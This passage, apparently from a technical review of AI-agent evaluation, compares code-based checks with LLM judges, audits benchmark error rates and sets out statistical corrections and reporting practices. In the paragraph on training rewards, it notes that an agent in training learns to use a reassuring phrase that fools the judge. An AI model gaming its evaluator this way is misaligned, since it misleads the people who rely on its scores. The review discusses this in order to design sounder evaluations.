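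*SCALECUA* (2026) also tested generated checks. Experts reviewed 160 runs on desktop and scientific software, looking at both the record of each run and the final state. The generated checks agreed with the experts on 82.5% of all runs and 78.0% of those from OSWorld. This is close to the agreement rate of OpenComputer's validators before their repairs, and no better than that of many LLM judges.

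### Four benchmarks in one audit

Vaghasiya and colleagues audited official verdicts from two benchmarks that rely mainly on code and two that use an LLM judge.

| Benchmark | Main evaluator | Agent | Runs | Disagreements | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench (retail) | Code | Kimi K2.6 | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| BFCL v4 | Code | MiniMax M2.7 | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| MCP-Atlas | LLM judge | MiniMax M2.7 | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
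| LiveMCPBench | LLM judge | MiniMax M2.7 | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |
| All | | | 496 | 92 | 18.5% |

Pooling the rows gives an error rate of 16% for code and 22% for judges, but we can learn little about the two methods from this because each benchmark has its own tasks, and τ²-Bench also has a different agent. The error rates of the two code-based benchmarks differ by more than the pooled rates do, and so do those of the two judges. MCP-Atlas's judge, which checks separate claims, made fewer errors than BFCL's code.

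LiveMCPBench's 30.5% also comes from one particular setup. The LiveMCPBench paper reports 81% agreement on Claude Sonnet 4's runs, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. Vaghasiya and colleagues found about 70% agreement with the default software, which uses GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and writes new key points for each evaluation. The agent, the judge and the criteria all differed between the two studies, so these figures don't show how much each contributed to the gap. The lower figure is still the relevant one for people who use the benchmark's default settings.

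Vaghasiya and colleagues don't make it entirely clear which runs the experts read. In one place, they write that annotators inspected each "flagged" instance, without saying how instances were flagged. Elsewhere, they describe all 496 runs as expert-reviewed, and their figure of 10.8 minutes per run is an average over all 496. If the experts read only suspicious runs and counted the rest as correct, the true error rates could be higher. If all three experts read every run, the 89 hours come to about 3.6 minutes per expert per run, which is quick for a long trajectory. The paper doesn't include how often the experts agreed before they discussed disputed cases, so a reader can't tell how many of the 92 disagreements were close calls.

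The team also introduces a new benchmark, Tool-Veritas, so it had an interest in finding faults in the benchmarks it audited. This is more a reason to check individual cases than to dismiss the audit. The cases the team describes in detail, such as the wrong flight total in τ²-Bench, are convincing.

### When code supplies the correct answers

Human labels are expensive, so some studies measure how well LLM judges agree with a code-based reference instead. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) did this with 3,808 synthetic requests, each in an easy, a medium and a hard wording. Five models planned the tool calls, and six judges scored the plans.

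Both the code and the judges gave four scores between 0 and 1: for the choice of tools, the names of the arguments, the order of the calls, and how much of the request they covered. The match on each score is

match = 1 − |code's score − judge's score|

and a judge's alignment is the average match. Alignment fell as requests became harder, and it fell about 1.5 times as fast when the judges had no reference sequence. On hard requests without a reference, Verma and colleagues report that all six judges converged on 77% to 82% regardless of their size, and they call this a structural ceiling.

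A good part of this comes from how alignment is measured. A judge that gives every plan full marks has a match of 1 − |p − 1| = p, where p is the code's score, so its alignment is the average of the code's scores. The next table compares that average with the real judges' alignment on hard requests without a reference. The small differences may reflect how the team averaged the scores.

| Model that planned the calls | Alignment of the six judges | Giving every plan full marks |
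|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.3% to 84.6% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.1% to 81.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% to 81.2% | 72.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.9% to 79.0% | 74.4% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 69.0% to 73.3% | 65.5% |

For the Llama 70B plans, the judges agreed with people no better than a rater who gave every plan full marks without reading it. The prompt encouraged this by telling judges without a reference to give full marks by default. The judges' scores were more informative for the other models' plans, but alignment still depended more on which model wrote the plan than on which model judged it. An alignment of 80% here can mean almost no agreement beyond what the default score would produce.

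Giving judges a reference helped some and hurt others. QwQ-32B had the highest alignment when given one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's alignment fell by 3.9 points and GPT-5.4's by 1.5. Verma and colleagues attribute these drops to judges relying too much on the reference.

All these results measure how closely a judge's scores match the code's, so a judge is marked down whenever it is right and the code is wrong. One request in the study is to work out how unusual a purchase is. The correct plan makes two independent calculations, one for the time and one for the amount, and then combines them. A model did the two calculations in the opposite order, which makes no difference. The code compared the calls position by position and gave the order a score of 0.33, while the judge, QwQ-32B, gave it 1.0. Verma and colleagues treat this as an ambiguity about what correct order means, but the judge was right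 about whether the plan works.

People checked the code's scores on 120 hard requests. They agreed with 92.7% of the 480 scores, but with only 82.5% of those for arguments, mostly because the code penalised extra arguments that the tools allowed. This support is weaker than it sounds because only one person reviewed each request, and saw the code's scores before judging.

35 of the code's 480 scores (7.3%) differed from people's, so using the human scores instead could raise or lower a judge's alignment by at most 7.3 points. The top two judges on hard requests with a reference, QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, were only 0.2 points apart, so the code's scores can't show which of them is closer to people.

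Verma and colleagues recomputed alignment using the human corrections, and all six judges scored lower. GPT-OSS-120B came first with 79.4%, and QwQ-32B fell from first to third by score, though the text lists it as fourth. The rankings before and after the corrections were only weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.26. Correcting 35 of 480 scores can lower a judge's alignment by at most 7.3 points, but four of the six judges fell by more than that, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which fell by 10.2. This is possible only if the calculation left out many of the other scores. The general warning that the judge that best matches the code may not best match people is sound, but the exact human-based ranking needs an explanation before anyone relies on it.

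*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) compared its scoring code with labels from people who could not see the code's scores. They labelled 140 records of single tool calls, ten for each type of disturbance introduced, such as a misleading tool name or a missing result. The code agreed with people on task success in 89.5% of cases, with a kappa of 0.777. A language model that labelled the same records agreed with people in 80.2%, with a kappa of 0.565.

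These figures cover only 86 of the 140 records, because the team excluded those that a reviewer found unclear. The code matched people on 77 of the 86. If reviewers had reached a verdict on the other 54, the code's agreement with them could have been anywhere from 55% to 94%. The sample also contains many difficult cases by design, so even a complete figure would not show how often the code errs on ordinary calls.

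### Differences between evaluators and differences between tasks

The table shows how closely the evaluators in each study agreed with people. The values for Lù and colleagues and the pooled values for Vaghasiya and colleagues are derived from their published figures.

| Study | What people reviewed | Code | LLM judge | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lù and colleagues | 1,106 web runs | 85% | 86% | Older judges and WebArena's original checks |
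| Wei and colleagues | 120 desktop runs | 94% | 79% | Tasks selected for code; judge saw only screenshots and the agent's record |
| Zheng and colleagues | 86 single tool calls | 90% | 80% | 54 unclear records left out |
| Vaghasiya and colleagues | 312 runs scored mainly by code, 184 by judges | 84% | 78% | Different tasks for code and judges |
| *SCALECUA* | 160 desktop and science runs | 82.5% | – | Automatically generated checks |
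| *iOSWorld* | 128 phone runs | – | Kappa of 0.64 or more | One agent in the main sample |
| Verma and colleagues | 480 scores for hard requests | 93% | 68% to 79% (alignment) | Reviewers saw the code's scores; judges have a different measure |

The top three studies in the table are the best evidence of how code and judges differ on the same tasks, because they applied both to the same agent outputs and used the same measure for both. Verma and colleagues also applied both, but used a different measure for the judges. In the top three, the judges' agreement with people was between 79% and 86%, and code's was between 85% and 94%. Within each study, code's agreement ranged from 1 point below the judge's to 15 points above it. Code did best where it could read exact state or compare a call with a known answer, and worst where it had to match free text. The quality of the checks also matters,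 since repairs raised OpenComputer's agreement by nine points.

The direction of the errors is more consistent than their number. Programmatic validators erred mostly by being too strict in *AgentRewardBench* and the τ²-Bench audit, while LLM judges erred mostly by being too lenient in *AgentRewardBench* and LiveMCPBench. This pattern doesn't always hold, since GPT-5.4 was a strict judge in *iOSWorld*.

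We can learn much less about code and judges in general from the differences between the four audited benchmarks, because the tasks, the software and in one case the agent changed along with the evaluator. A fairer test would include tasks that code can't fully check and give the judge the same state that the code reads. None of the studies in the table does both.

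## From verdicts to a score: evaluator error and chance

Most benchmarks report one number for each agent, the share of tasks it passed. Evaluator errors can push this number up or down, and it also varies by chance from one run to the next. A developer who knows how often the evaluator errs can partly correct for those errors, and repeated runs reduce the effect of chance.

### Correcting a pass rate

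Let p be the agent's true success rate, r the evaluator's recall and c its specificity. The evaluator passes a share r of the true successes and a share 1 − c of the true failures, so the pass rate it reports is

q = r·p + (1 − c)(1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (q + c − 1) / (r + c − 1)

Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks, and the judge has a recall of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.75. The reported score is 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.67. The formula recovers the true success rate, 0.42/0.70 = 0.60. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for LLM judges in the same way.

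Whether the judge overrates or underrates an agent depends on the agent's true success rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that false passes and false fails cancel out when that rate is (1 − c)/(2 − r − c). For this judge, that is 83%, so it overrates agents below 83% and underrates those above it. It also shrinks differences between agents, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 7.

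### When the correction is unstable

The denominator, r + c − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one that passes failures as often as successes. Dividing by J magnifies every error in the numerator. With a J of 0.70, a one-point error in the score becomes 1.4 points, and with a J of 0.20 it becomes 5.

The formula can also give impossible answers. With the error rates above, a score of 20% gives a true success rate of −7%. Either chance has produced an unusually low score, or the error rates are wrong for this agent. The correction also fails when the judge finds no failures, because it has nothing to scale up. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that this happened with a judge of transaction agents in one batch. Only human review can then show how many failures the judge missed.

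In practice, r and c are estimates from runs that people have labelled. If the evaluator scores n runs, and people separately label m₁ successes and m₀ failures, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² · c(1 − c)/m₀ + p² · r(1 − r)/m₁] / J²

The next table applies this to the example, with 1,000 runs on different tasks and another 100 that people labelled, 60 of them successes.

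| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score, uncorrected | 67% | ±2.9 points |
| Corrected, with r and c known exactly | 60% | ±4.2 points |
| Corrected, with r and c estimated from the 100 labelled runs | 60% | ±9.9 points |
| The 100 human verdicts alone | 60% | ±9.6 points |

The uncorrected score has the narrowest interval, but that interval doesn't contain the true rate. The corrected score is no more precise than an estimate from the 100 human verdicts alone, so the 1,000 automatic verdicts add no precision in this case.

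Lee and colleagues calculate when the correction is worth using. If a judge's recall and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% before the judge can beat human labels alone, even with unlimited automatic verdicts. None of the seven judges they compared with this threshold reached it when comparing chatbot replies, although GPT-4.1 mini did on an easier benchmark.

### One correction for two agents

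A judge's error rates may also differ between agents. Suppose agent A succeeds on 60% of tasks and agent B on 55%. The judge's recall is 0.95 for both, but it passes 15% of A's failures and 30% of B's, perhaps because B writes more convincing closing messages.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 60.0% | 55.0% |
| Judge's score | 63.0% | 65.8% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 60.0% | 63.4% |
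| Corrected with B's error rates | 50.8% | 55.0% |
| Each corrected with its own error rates | 60.0% | 55.0% |

The judge scores B higher than A, and B stays ahead after any correction that uses the same r and c for both agents, because the formula preserves the order of the scores as long as J is positive. The correction also widens B's false lead from 2.8 points to 3.4 with A's error rates and to 4.2 with B's.

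Precision measured on A doesn't apply to B either. It is 90% for A (57 true successes out of every 63 passes) but 79% for B. A developer could estimate the true success rate as score × precision / recall, but using A's precision for B gives an estimate of 63% instead of 55%.

High precision is also a poor guide to whether a judge ranks agents correctly. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 combinations of judging method and model on 931 phone runs labelled by people. Across these judges, precision had no correlation with how well the judge reproduced the human ranking of agents, while F1, which combines precision and recall, had a correlation of 0.90. A very strict judge can have high precision and still reject more successful runs from one agent than from another.

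### How much error rates differ between real agents

In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) found a similar reversal in τ-bench's retail tasks. The database check passed 71.1% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's attempts and 62.0% of GPT-4o's. Three LLM judges also ranked Claude higher, but another, GPT-6 Sol, put GPT-4o ahead by 17.8 points.

The difference in this case was mainly in recall. The shop's policy forbids agents to call a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and the judge, GPT-6 Sol, cited it in nearly a third of its rejections of Claude's successful runs. The database check doesn't test for the rule, so the judge was arguably applying the policy more faithfully than the benchmark does. But the judge never cited the rule when rejecting GPT-4o's successful runs, although GPT-4o often broke it too.

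Li also had three judges assess patches by 35 coding agents on 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The judges read the issue and the patch but could not run the tests. One judge, GPT-6 Sol, passed between 2% and 69% of the patches that had failed the tests, depending on the agent. All three judges were more likely to pass failed patches from stronger agents. Faulty tests could explain some of these "false passes", but a separate review by another model found no sign that faulty tests explained the higher rate for stronger agents.

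Correcting a new agent version's score with the judge's error rates on the old version increased the error in the estimated difference between versions in 59 of 60 comparisons. The average error rose from 3.8 points to 19.5. Low values of J, typically between 0.19 and 0.38, explain part of the increase. In simulations where the judge had the same error rates for every agent, the correction still increased the error, but by a factor of about 1.7 instead of 5.

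Judges can treat agents differently without knowing which agent they are judging. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest third of runs but 18% to 48% among the longest. An agent that takes more steps to reach the same result would then get a lower score.

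### Twenty-three runs of LiveMCPBench

Even a perfect evaluator gives different scores when an agent succeeds on a task in one run and fails in the next. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same LiveMCPBench setup 23 times on all 95 tasks. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The agent produced new trajectories each time, and the default software also generated new key points and new judge verdicts, so the spread reflects variation in all three.

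An 18.9-point range looks alarming, but chance alone could produce almost all of it. If each task had a 69.4% chance of passing, independently of the others, the standard deviation of the score would be

√(0.694 × 0.306 / 95) = 4.7 points

The expected range over 23 runs is about 3.9 standard deviations, or 18 points. The reruns are therefore weak evidence that this judge is unusually erratic, but much better evidence that a single run on 95 tasks is too imprecise for close comparisons. With a standard deviation of 4.7 points, the 95% interval for a single run is about ±9 points, and two agents with one independent run each would have to differ by about 13 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

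If verdicts are independent, 4.7 points is the largest standard deviation that chance could produce, and tasks that always pass or always fail would lower it because they add no variation. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of a coding agent under the same conditions, in which 16 of 32 test cases gave the same result every time. If half of LiveMCPBench's tasks were equally stable, chance would give a standard deviation of at most 3.6 points. The observed 5.4 would then suggest that something affected many tasks in the same run, such as a server outage. Counting how often each task passed across the 23 runs would help to settle this.

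### Separating agent noise from judge noise

Vaghasiya and colleagues point out that isolating the judge's share requires rescoring fixed trajectories. A developer could do this in four steps:

1. Run the agent once on every task, and save the trajectories, the final states and one set of key points.
2. Rescore the saved runs several times with the same key points. Any variation comes from the judge's verdicts.
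3. Rescore them several times with newly written key points. This adds variation from the rubric.
4. Run the agent again from the start several times, with new key points each time. This adds variation from the agent.

If the sources are independent, their variances add. Suppose the standard deviations in steps 2, 3 and 4 are 2.0, 3.0 and 5.4 points. The rubric then contributes √(3.0² − 2.0²) = 2.2 points and the agent √(5.4² − 3.0²) = 4.5. Repeating steps 2 and 3 on a few other sets of saved runs would show whether the first set was typical.

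Other benchmark papers report parts of this experiment, with mixed results. *MM-ToolSandBox* reports standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points for full reruns with two agents, and 0.95 and 0.79 when only the judge ran again. The second agent's judge-only figure is higher than its full-rerun figure, even though a full rerun includes the judge. This is probably because each figure comes from only three runs. With so few runs, the true standard deviation could easily be half the estimate or several times larger.

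In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), new answers from the model caused 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as new verdicts from the judges. But in web design tests, *The Verification Horizon* (2026) found that the judge was the main obstacle to reproducible scores for one of the models, Qwen3.7. Developers therefore need to measure how much variance comes from the model and how much from the judge on their own benchmark.

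Replacing the judge with code removes only the judge's share of the variance. In AgentLens, code-based checks of whether the agent had finished accounted for 60.5% of the variance in the overall score, because the agent finished some tasks in one run but not in the next. Results can vary even when the model's temperature is set to zero, which is supposed to remove deliberate randomness from its output. *WatchPoint* (2026) reports that 11.5% of 980 coding tasks changed between pass and fail across two such runs.

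The split also shows where to spend money. With n tasks, m runs per task and k judge calls per run, *CyclicJudge* (2026) gives the random part of the variance as

V(task)/n + V(run)/(n·m) + V(judge)/(n·m·k)

Extra judge calls reduce only the last term. Extra runs reduce the last two, and extra tasks reduce all three. None of them removes a bias that the judge repeats on every call.

### Correcting automatic verdicts with human labels

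Prediction-powered inference combines a small human-labelled sample with a large set of automatic verdicts. It doesn't estimate r and c. Instead, it starts from the human success rate in the sample and adjusts it according to how the sample differs from the full set:

estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate in full set − judge's rate in sample)

Suppose the judge passes 67% of an agent's 1,000 runs. People label another 100 runs, chosen at random, and accept 62, while the judge passes 70 of the same 100. The judge's pass rate is three points higher on this sample, so the sample was apparently a little easier than the 1,000 runs. With λ = 1, the estimate is the human pass rate minus those three points, or 62 − 3 = 59%.

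The weight λ determines how much the judge's verdicts affect the estimate. A later version of the method, PPI++, sets λ to the value that gives the narrowest interval, which is about 0.7 for the judge in this example. The estimate is then 59.9%, with an interval of about ±6.9 points, compared with ±9.6 for the human labels alone. If the judge is useless, λ falls to about zero and the result depends almost entirely on the human labels. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, contrasts this with the formula that divides by J, which becomes very unstable when the judge is poor.

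Fiedler compared the methods on two models' answers to biology questions. One judge's raw scores put the model that was truly 4.8 points better 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with error rates from only one of them put it 33.0 points behind. PPI++, with separate labels for each model, correctly put it ahead, but by 14.9 points, which is much too large a gap. Human labels can't fully correct a comparison when the judge is this poor and the sample is small.

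Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer the formula with r and c, because it still works when the labelled runs have a different success rate from the runs being scored, whereas prediction-powered inference can be biased. This requires the judge's error rates to stay the same, and Li's results show that they can differ greatly between agents. For a ranking, it is safer to label a new random sample of each agent's runs and use PPI++. In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, Ameur and colleagues found that one shared correction never recovered the true ranking in 250 attempts, and its average error reached 24.5 points for one agent. With random human audits, the average error for every agent was below 0.3 points.

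The savings in labelling can be small. When Li compared pairs of agents using 80 labelled tasks, PPI++ narrowed the interval by 13% on AgentRewardBench and 5% on SWE-bench Verified. Two versions of an agent usually succeed on many of the same tasks, so the comparison depends on the few where they differ, and the judges were not good at identifying those. Without the adjustable weight, the interval was wider than with human labels alone.

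Before they start, developers should also decide how many runs to label. Ameur and colleagues simulated checking an ordinary 95% interval after every run, up to 3,000 runs. The interval contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of the simulations. Developers who want to stop as soon as the result looks clear need a wider interval designed for repeated checks.

### What to report

A reader can judge a benchmark score only with some information about how the developers produced it. A report should include:

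- The exact version of the evaluator: the code, the task data, the judge model, its prompt and its rubric. It should also state whether the software writes a new rubric for each run.
- Recall and specificity for each agent, with the number of labelled successes and failures behind them and the way the developers chose those runs. Fiedler also recommends reporting J and how much it differs between agents.
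- The raw score next to any corrected one, and the name of the correction method.
- The number of complete runs, with their mean and standard deviation. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) warns that a single run can make an inconsistent agent look either strong or weak.
- A 95% interval for each score and for each important difference between agents, with an explanation of what it covers. An interval based only on repeated judge calls leaves out variation in the agent and the choice of tasks. For a difference, the calculation should pair the agents' results on the same tasks.
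- Results for each task template. Many benchmarks make several tasks from one template by changing a name or a date, and one faulty check can then affect all of them.

Shared templates also widen the intervals. Suppose 100 tasks come from 20 templates with five tasks each, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.5. The score's variance is then 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as large as it would be for independent tasks, so the 100 tasks give about as much information as 33 independent ones. A developer can account for this with a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole templates at random and recalculates the score.

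Ameur and colleagues simulated the same problem with eight equally good agents and 400 tasks from 40 code repositories. Treating the tasks as independent produced at least one false difference between agents in 18.8% of simulations. Grouping them by repository reduced this to 3.5%.

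## Choosing an evaluator and combining the two kinds

A single task often has some criteria that code can check and others that require judgment, so it makes sense to choose an evaluator for each criterion instead of one for the whole task. Anthropic recommends using code where possible, LLM judges where necessary or where flexibility helps, and limited human review to validate the results. Developers still have to work out when code can do the check and whether it is worth the work of writing it.

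### Six questions about each criterion

| Question | Evaluator | Main labour |
|---|---|---|
| Can code read the outcome from the final state? | If so, a state check | Getting access to the state and writing the check |
| Is there one right answer, or many? | Code for one answer, or for many that a rule can describe; otherwise a judge | Confirming the reference, or collecting varied correct solutions |
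| Does the answer change with time? | Code that fetches the current value, or a judge that sees fresh evidence | Maintaining the live source and saving what it returned |
| Does it depend on appearance or tone? | A judge, or people if the judge proves unreliable | Writing a rubric and labelling runs |
| Will anyone compare scores over several years? | Code, or a judge model that the developer can keep | Storing runs and software versions |
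| Will the verdict serve as a training reward? | Code that the agent cannot influence | Reading rewarded runs throughout training |

Code can check some tasks that have many right answers. If an agent has to book a free meeting room for six people, there may be 20 correct outcomes, but code can test whether the agent booked one room, whether the room was free and whether it seats six. Rules like these can't define a useful summary of a report, so checking a summary for usefulness takes a judge.

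Before an LLM judge grades appearance or tone, two people should apply the rubric to the same runs. If they often disagree, a better judge won't help, and the developer should rewrite the criterion or leave it out of the pass rate.

Training rewards need the most caution, because training reinforces whatever earns a false pass. A reassuring phrase that fools the judge in 1% of runs barely affects a benchmark score, but an agent in training will use it more and more. Code can have loopholes too, but a developer can close one and rerun the check to confirm the fix. If the reward must also cover tone, the judge's score should count only after the code has confirmed that the agent did the task.

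Most of the work of checking runs with code comes before the first run, while human review takes about the same time for every run. Suppose the checks for one task take two hours to write and test. People could review 11 runs in that time, at the 10.8 minutes per run that Vaghasiya and colleagues report. Human review therefore takes less time for a small pilot, but code is faster overall for a benchmark that will score dozens of agents.

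A judge needs less labour per task, but someone has to calibrate it. According to *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), a proposed standard for evaluating agents, this typically requires more than 100 labelled examples, which comes to about 18 hours at the same rate. One set of labels can cover many tasks, but the developer needs new ones after changing the judge, and probably for agents that behave very differently.

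### Code first, judge second

Tool-Veritas, the benchmark that Vaghasiya and colleagues built after their audit, gives code the first and stronger say. Its tasks cover 16 areas, including files, banking and calendars. After each turn, code tests every required state predicate and multiplies the results:

C = g₁ × g₂ × … × gₘ

Each g is 1 if its predicate holds and 0 if it doesn't, so one failed predicate makes C zero. An LLM judge then scores only what the predicates can't capture reliably, such as whether the agent communicated well and followed policy. The judge can reject a run that passed the state checks but can't overturn a failed check.

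Six models attempted 70 tasks each, and experts reviewed all 420 runs:

| | Experts: success | Experts: failure |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-Veritas: pass | 346 | 0 |
| Tool-Veritas: fail | 19 | 55 |

The benchmark agreed with the experts on 401 runs (95.5%), which gives a kappa of 0.83. It made no false passes, but there were only 55 failed runs, so the true rate of false passes could be as high as about 5%.

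The judge barely affected this result. The state checks passed 348 runs and the final evaluator passed 346, so the judge rejected only two. Depending on whether the experts accepted those two, the state checks alone would have matched their verdicts on between 399 and 403 runs. The study provides good evidence for careful state checks but little evidence on whether adding a judge helps. The team also wrote the benchmark's tasks, and could favour tasks whose results are easy to check with code. Vaghasiya and colleagues treat the figures as support for the design, not as a controlled comparison with the benchmarks they audited.

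The 19 false fails also distort the comparison between models. Experts accepted 66 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs and 64 of GPT-4o mini's, a difference of two tasks. The benchmark passed all 66 of Sonnet's but only 58 of GPT-4o mini's, which widened the difference to eight.

Letting the judge overrule the code would recover some of these runs, but it would also pass runs that did fail. Experts accepted between 17 and 19 of the 72 runs that failed the state checks. In LiveMCPBench, the judge passed 93% of successful runs and 46% of failed ones. At those rates, a judge that reconsidered all 72 runs would correctly pass 16 to 18 and wrongly pass about 25. Agreement with the experts would improve only if the judge rejected more than about 70% of the runs that the experts rejected, and even then the benchmark would have false passes where it had none before.

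A judge can more safely settle cases that the code marks as unclear. In *VAKRA* (2026), a benchmark of questions that require several tool calls, code reruns the agent's calls and compares the set of responses with the reference set. If they match only partly, or differ in format, a judge decides whether the agent retrieved all the necessary information. Runs that pass this stage then have their final answer judged. This method requires code that can return "unclear" as well as "yes" and "no".

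### Using a judge to debug the code

In OpenComputer, the benchmark of desktop tasks, a judge helps to repair the validators but has no part in the final score. Wei and colleagues describe a loop with four steps:

1. A strong agent attempts about 15 fairly easy tasks in each application, and the system saves each run and its final state.
2. The validator checks the final state, and an LLM judge separately assesses each criterion from the record of the run.
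3. Where the two disagree, the system decides whether the agent or the check was at fault.
4. If the check was at fault, the system revises it and runs it again on the saved state, up to three times. It may change the validator's code and documentation but not the task, the run or the expected outcome.

In the test on 450 runs, the loop repaired 68 of the 76 faulty checks it found, most of them in one round. It raised the validators' agreement with people on 120 separately reviewed runs by about nine percentage points, to 94.1%, which is a large gain for little human labour. A single repair can correct many tasks because they share code for reading an application's state.

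The loop examines only runs where the validator and the judge disagree, so it misses any mistake they share. If their errors are independent, the fraction of validator errors it misses equals the judge's error rate. On the 120 reviewed runs, the judge disagreed with people 21% of the time, and the unrepaired validators did so about 15% of the time. If the judge in the loop had the same 21% error rate, both would have been wrong on about 3% of runs (0.15 × 0.21), roughly half of the 5.9% disagreement that remained after the repairs.

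It is probably too optimistic to assume that the code and the judge make errors independently, because they assess the same list of criteria. If a criterion in the music task requires only that the score have at least 52 notes, the judge will agree with the code even if every note is wrong. The repair loop can also add errors, because it stops when the check agrees with the judge. If the judge was wrong and the system attributed the disagreement to the check, the repair builds the judge's mistake into the code.

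To find shared mistakes, people should read some of the runs on which the code and the judge agree. A developer can also give another judge only the user's request and check whether it identifies a requirement missing from the list of criteria.

### Reporting the scores side by side

*MCP-BENCH* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports separate scores from code and from a judge for 104 tasks on live MCP servers. The code measures how many calls name an existing tool, have correctly structured arguments and run without an error. The judge rates task completion, tool use and planning five times, with the questions in different orders, and the software averages the results. The table shows four of the 20 models. Every column except the last is calculated from the published sub-scores.

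| Model | Valid calls (code) | Task completion (judge) | Tool use (judge) | Planning (judge) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.749 |
| o3 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.715 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.681 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.428 |

The separate columns let a reader distinguish an agent that can't form valid calls from one that plans badly. They also show that the top models differ almost entirely in their judge scores, because nearly all their calls are valid.

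The overall score is harder to interpret. It is the unweighted average of the other four columns, so valid calls contribute 0.23 of Llama's 0.428, more than half. An agent whose calls were all valid but went to irrelevant tools could get 0.25 without helping the user. Wang and colleagues tried other weights and found that the rankings hardly changed, which supports the order of the models, but the score still doesn't measure how often they succeed.

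*KnowU-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of personalised phone tasks, adjusts the weight for each task:

score = λ × code's score + (1 − λ) × judge's score

Here λ is 1 if code can check the whole task and 0 if the task is purely a matter of quality. In between, the judge gets more weight when more requirements depend on the user's preferences. This suits mixed tasks better than a fixed weight, but any average lets a strong result on one part make up for a failure on another. If an agent never created the calendar event, a pleasant conversation shouldn't earn it most of the credit. Averages work better for comparing the quality of runs that have already met the essential requirements.

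Wang and colleagues also compared judge models by asking people to rate, from 0 to 2, how much they agreed with each judge's scores. GPT-4o mini, at $0.60 per million output tokens, got 0.95; o4-mini, at $4.40, got 1.43; and Claude Sonnet 4, at $15, got 1.48. The team made o4-mini the default because Claude Sonnet 4 cost more than three times as much and its rating was only 0.05 higher.

### The case for code alone

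OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini, the judge used in MCP-Bench. So most teams that run the benchmark now need a different judge, and their scores may not be comparable with the published ones.

In *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by scoring their benchmark only with code. Its 100 tasks involve editing or creating documents, spreadsheets and slides, and each takes a person 2.3 hours on average. They rejected human reviewers as expensive, slow, subjective and hard to reproduce. They object to LLM judges because models improve quickly, so a benchmark's maintainers will eventually change the judge, and older scores may no longer be comparable.

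Their code first runs usability checks, such as whether the file opens and remains editable. It then adds points for completed requirements and subtracts points for damage:

score = U × max(0, points earned − penalties) / (maximum points)

U is 1 if the file passes every usability check and 0 otherwise. Each item is worth 1, 3 or 5 points, depending on how much work it would take a person to do or repair. Suppose a task has three requirements worth 5, 3 and 1 points. An agent that meets the first two but causes 3 points of damage to the layout gets (8 − 3)/9, or 56%. If the file won't open, the agent gets zero.

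This takes a lot of expert labour, even with models drafting the rubrics and the code. There are 219 usability checks and 2,009 scoring items, or about 22 per task. Experts revised the rubrics, inspected the code and scored agents' files by hand, then compared their scores with the code's, item by item. Where the two differed, they corrected the code, clarified the rubric, settled on one interpretation or allowed another valid method. The process resembles OpenComputer's repair loop with people in place of the judge, so it avoids the judge's errors but costs much more.

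The main objection to using only code is that it limits a benchmark to what code can check. Zhou and colleagues removed subjective requirements that they could not evaluate reliably, and had experts rewrite subjective rubric items as concrete properties. A request for professional-looking slides might become a check that all headings use the same font, but slides can pass that check and still look unprofessional. OpenComputer's developers left out 17 tasks, which they plan to release for research on combining code with visual judgment. Anyone who wants to know whether an agent can replace an office worker needs some evidence about appearance, even if that evidence is less precise.

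Repeatable scores can also be wrong. Zhou and colleagues report no final rate of agreement between their code and experts. They also scored the work of human office workers, using the best of at least two submissions for each task. The average was only 27.8 out of 100, and 29% of the tasks scored zero, although an expert had accepted every submission. The experts did not check everything, so they may have missed serious faults. But the code may also be rejecting files that a customer would use. Reading the 29 sets of files that scored zero would help to settle this.

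The argument about comparability is strongest for judges that a company can withdraw. *VAKRA* uses GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download, so the same judge will still be available in five years, although it will probably look weak by then. Code doesn't guarantee comparability either, since fixing a faulty check changes the scores. For office files, it seems better to check the facts with code and report a judge's score for appearance separately, so that readers who don't trust the judge can ignore its score.

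### Cancel, refund and explain

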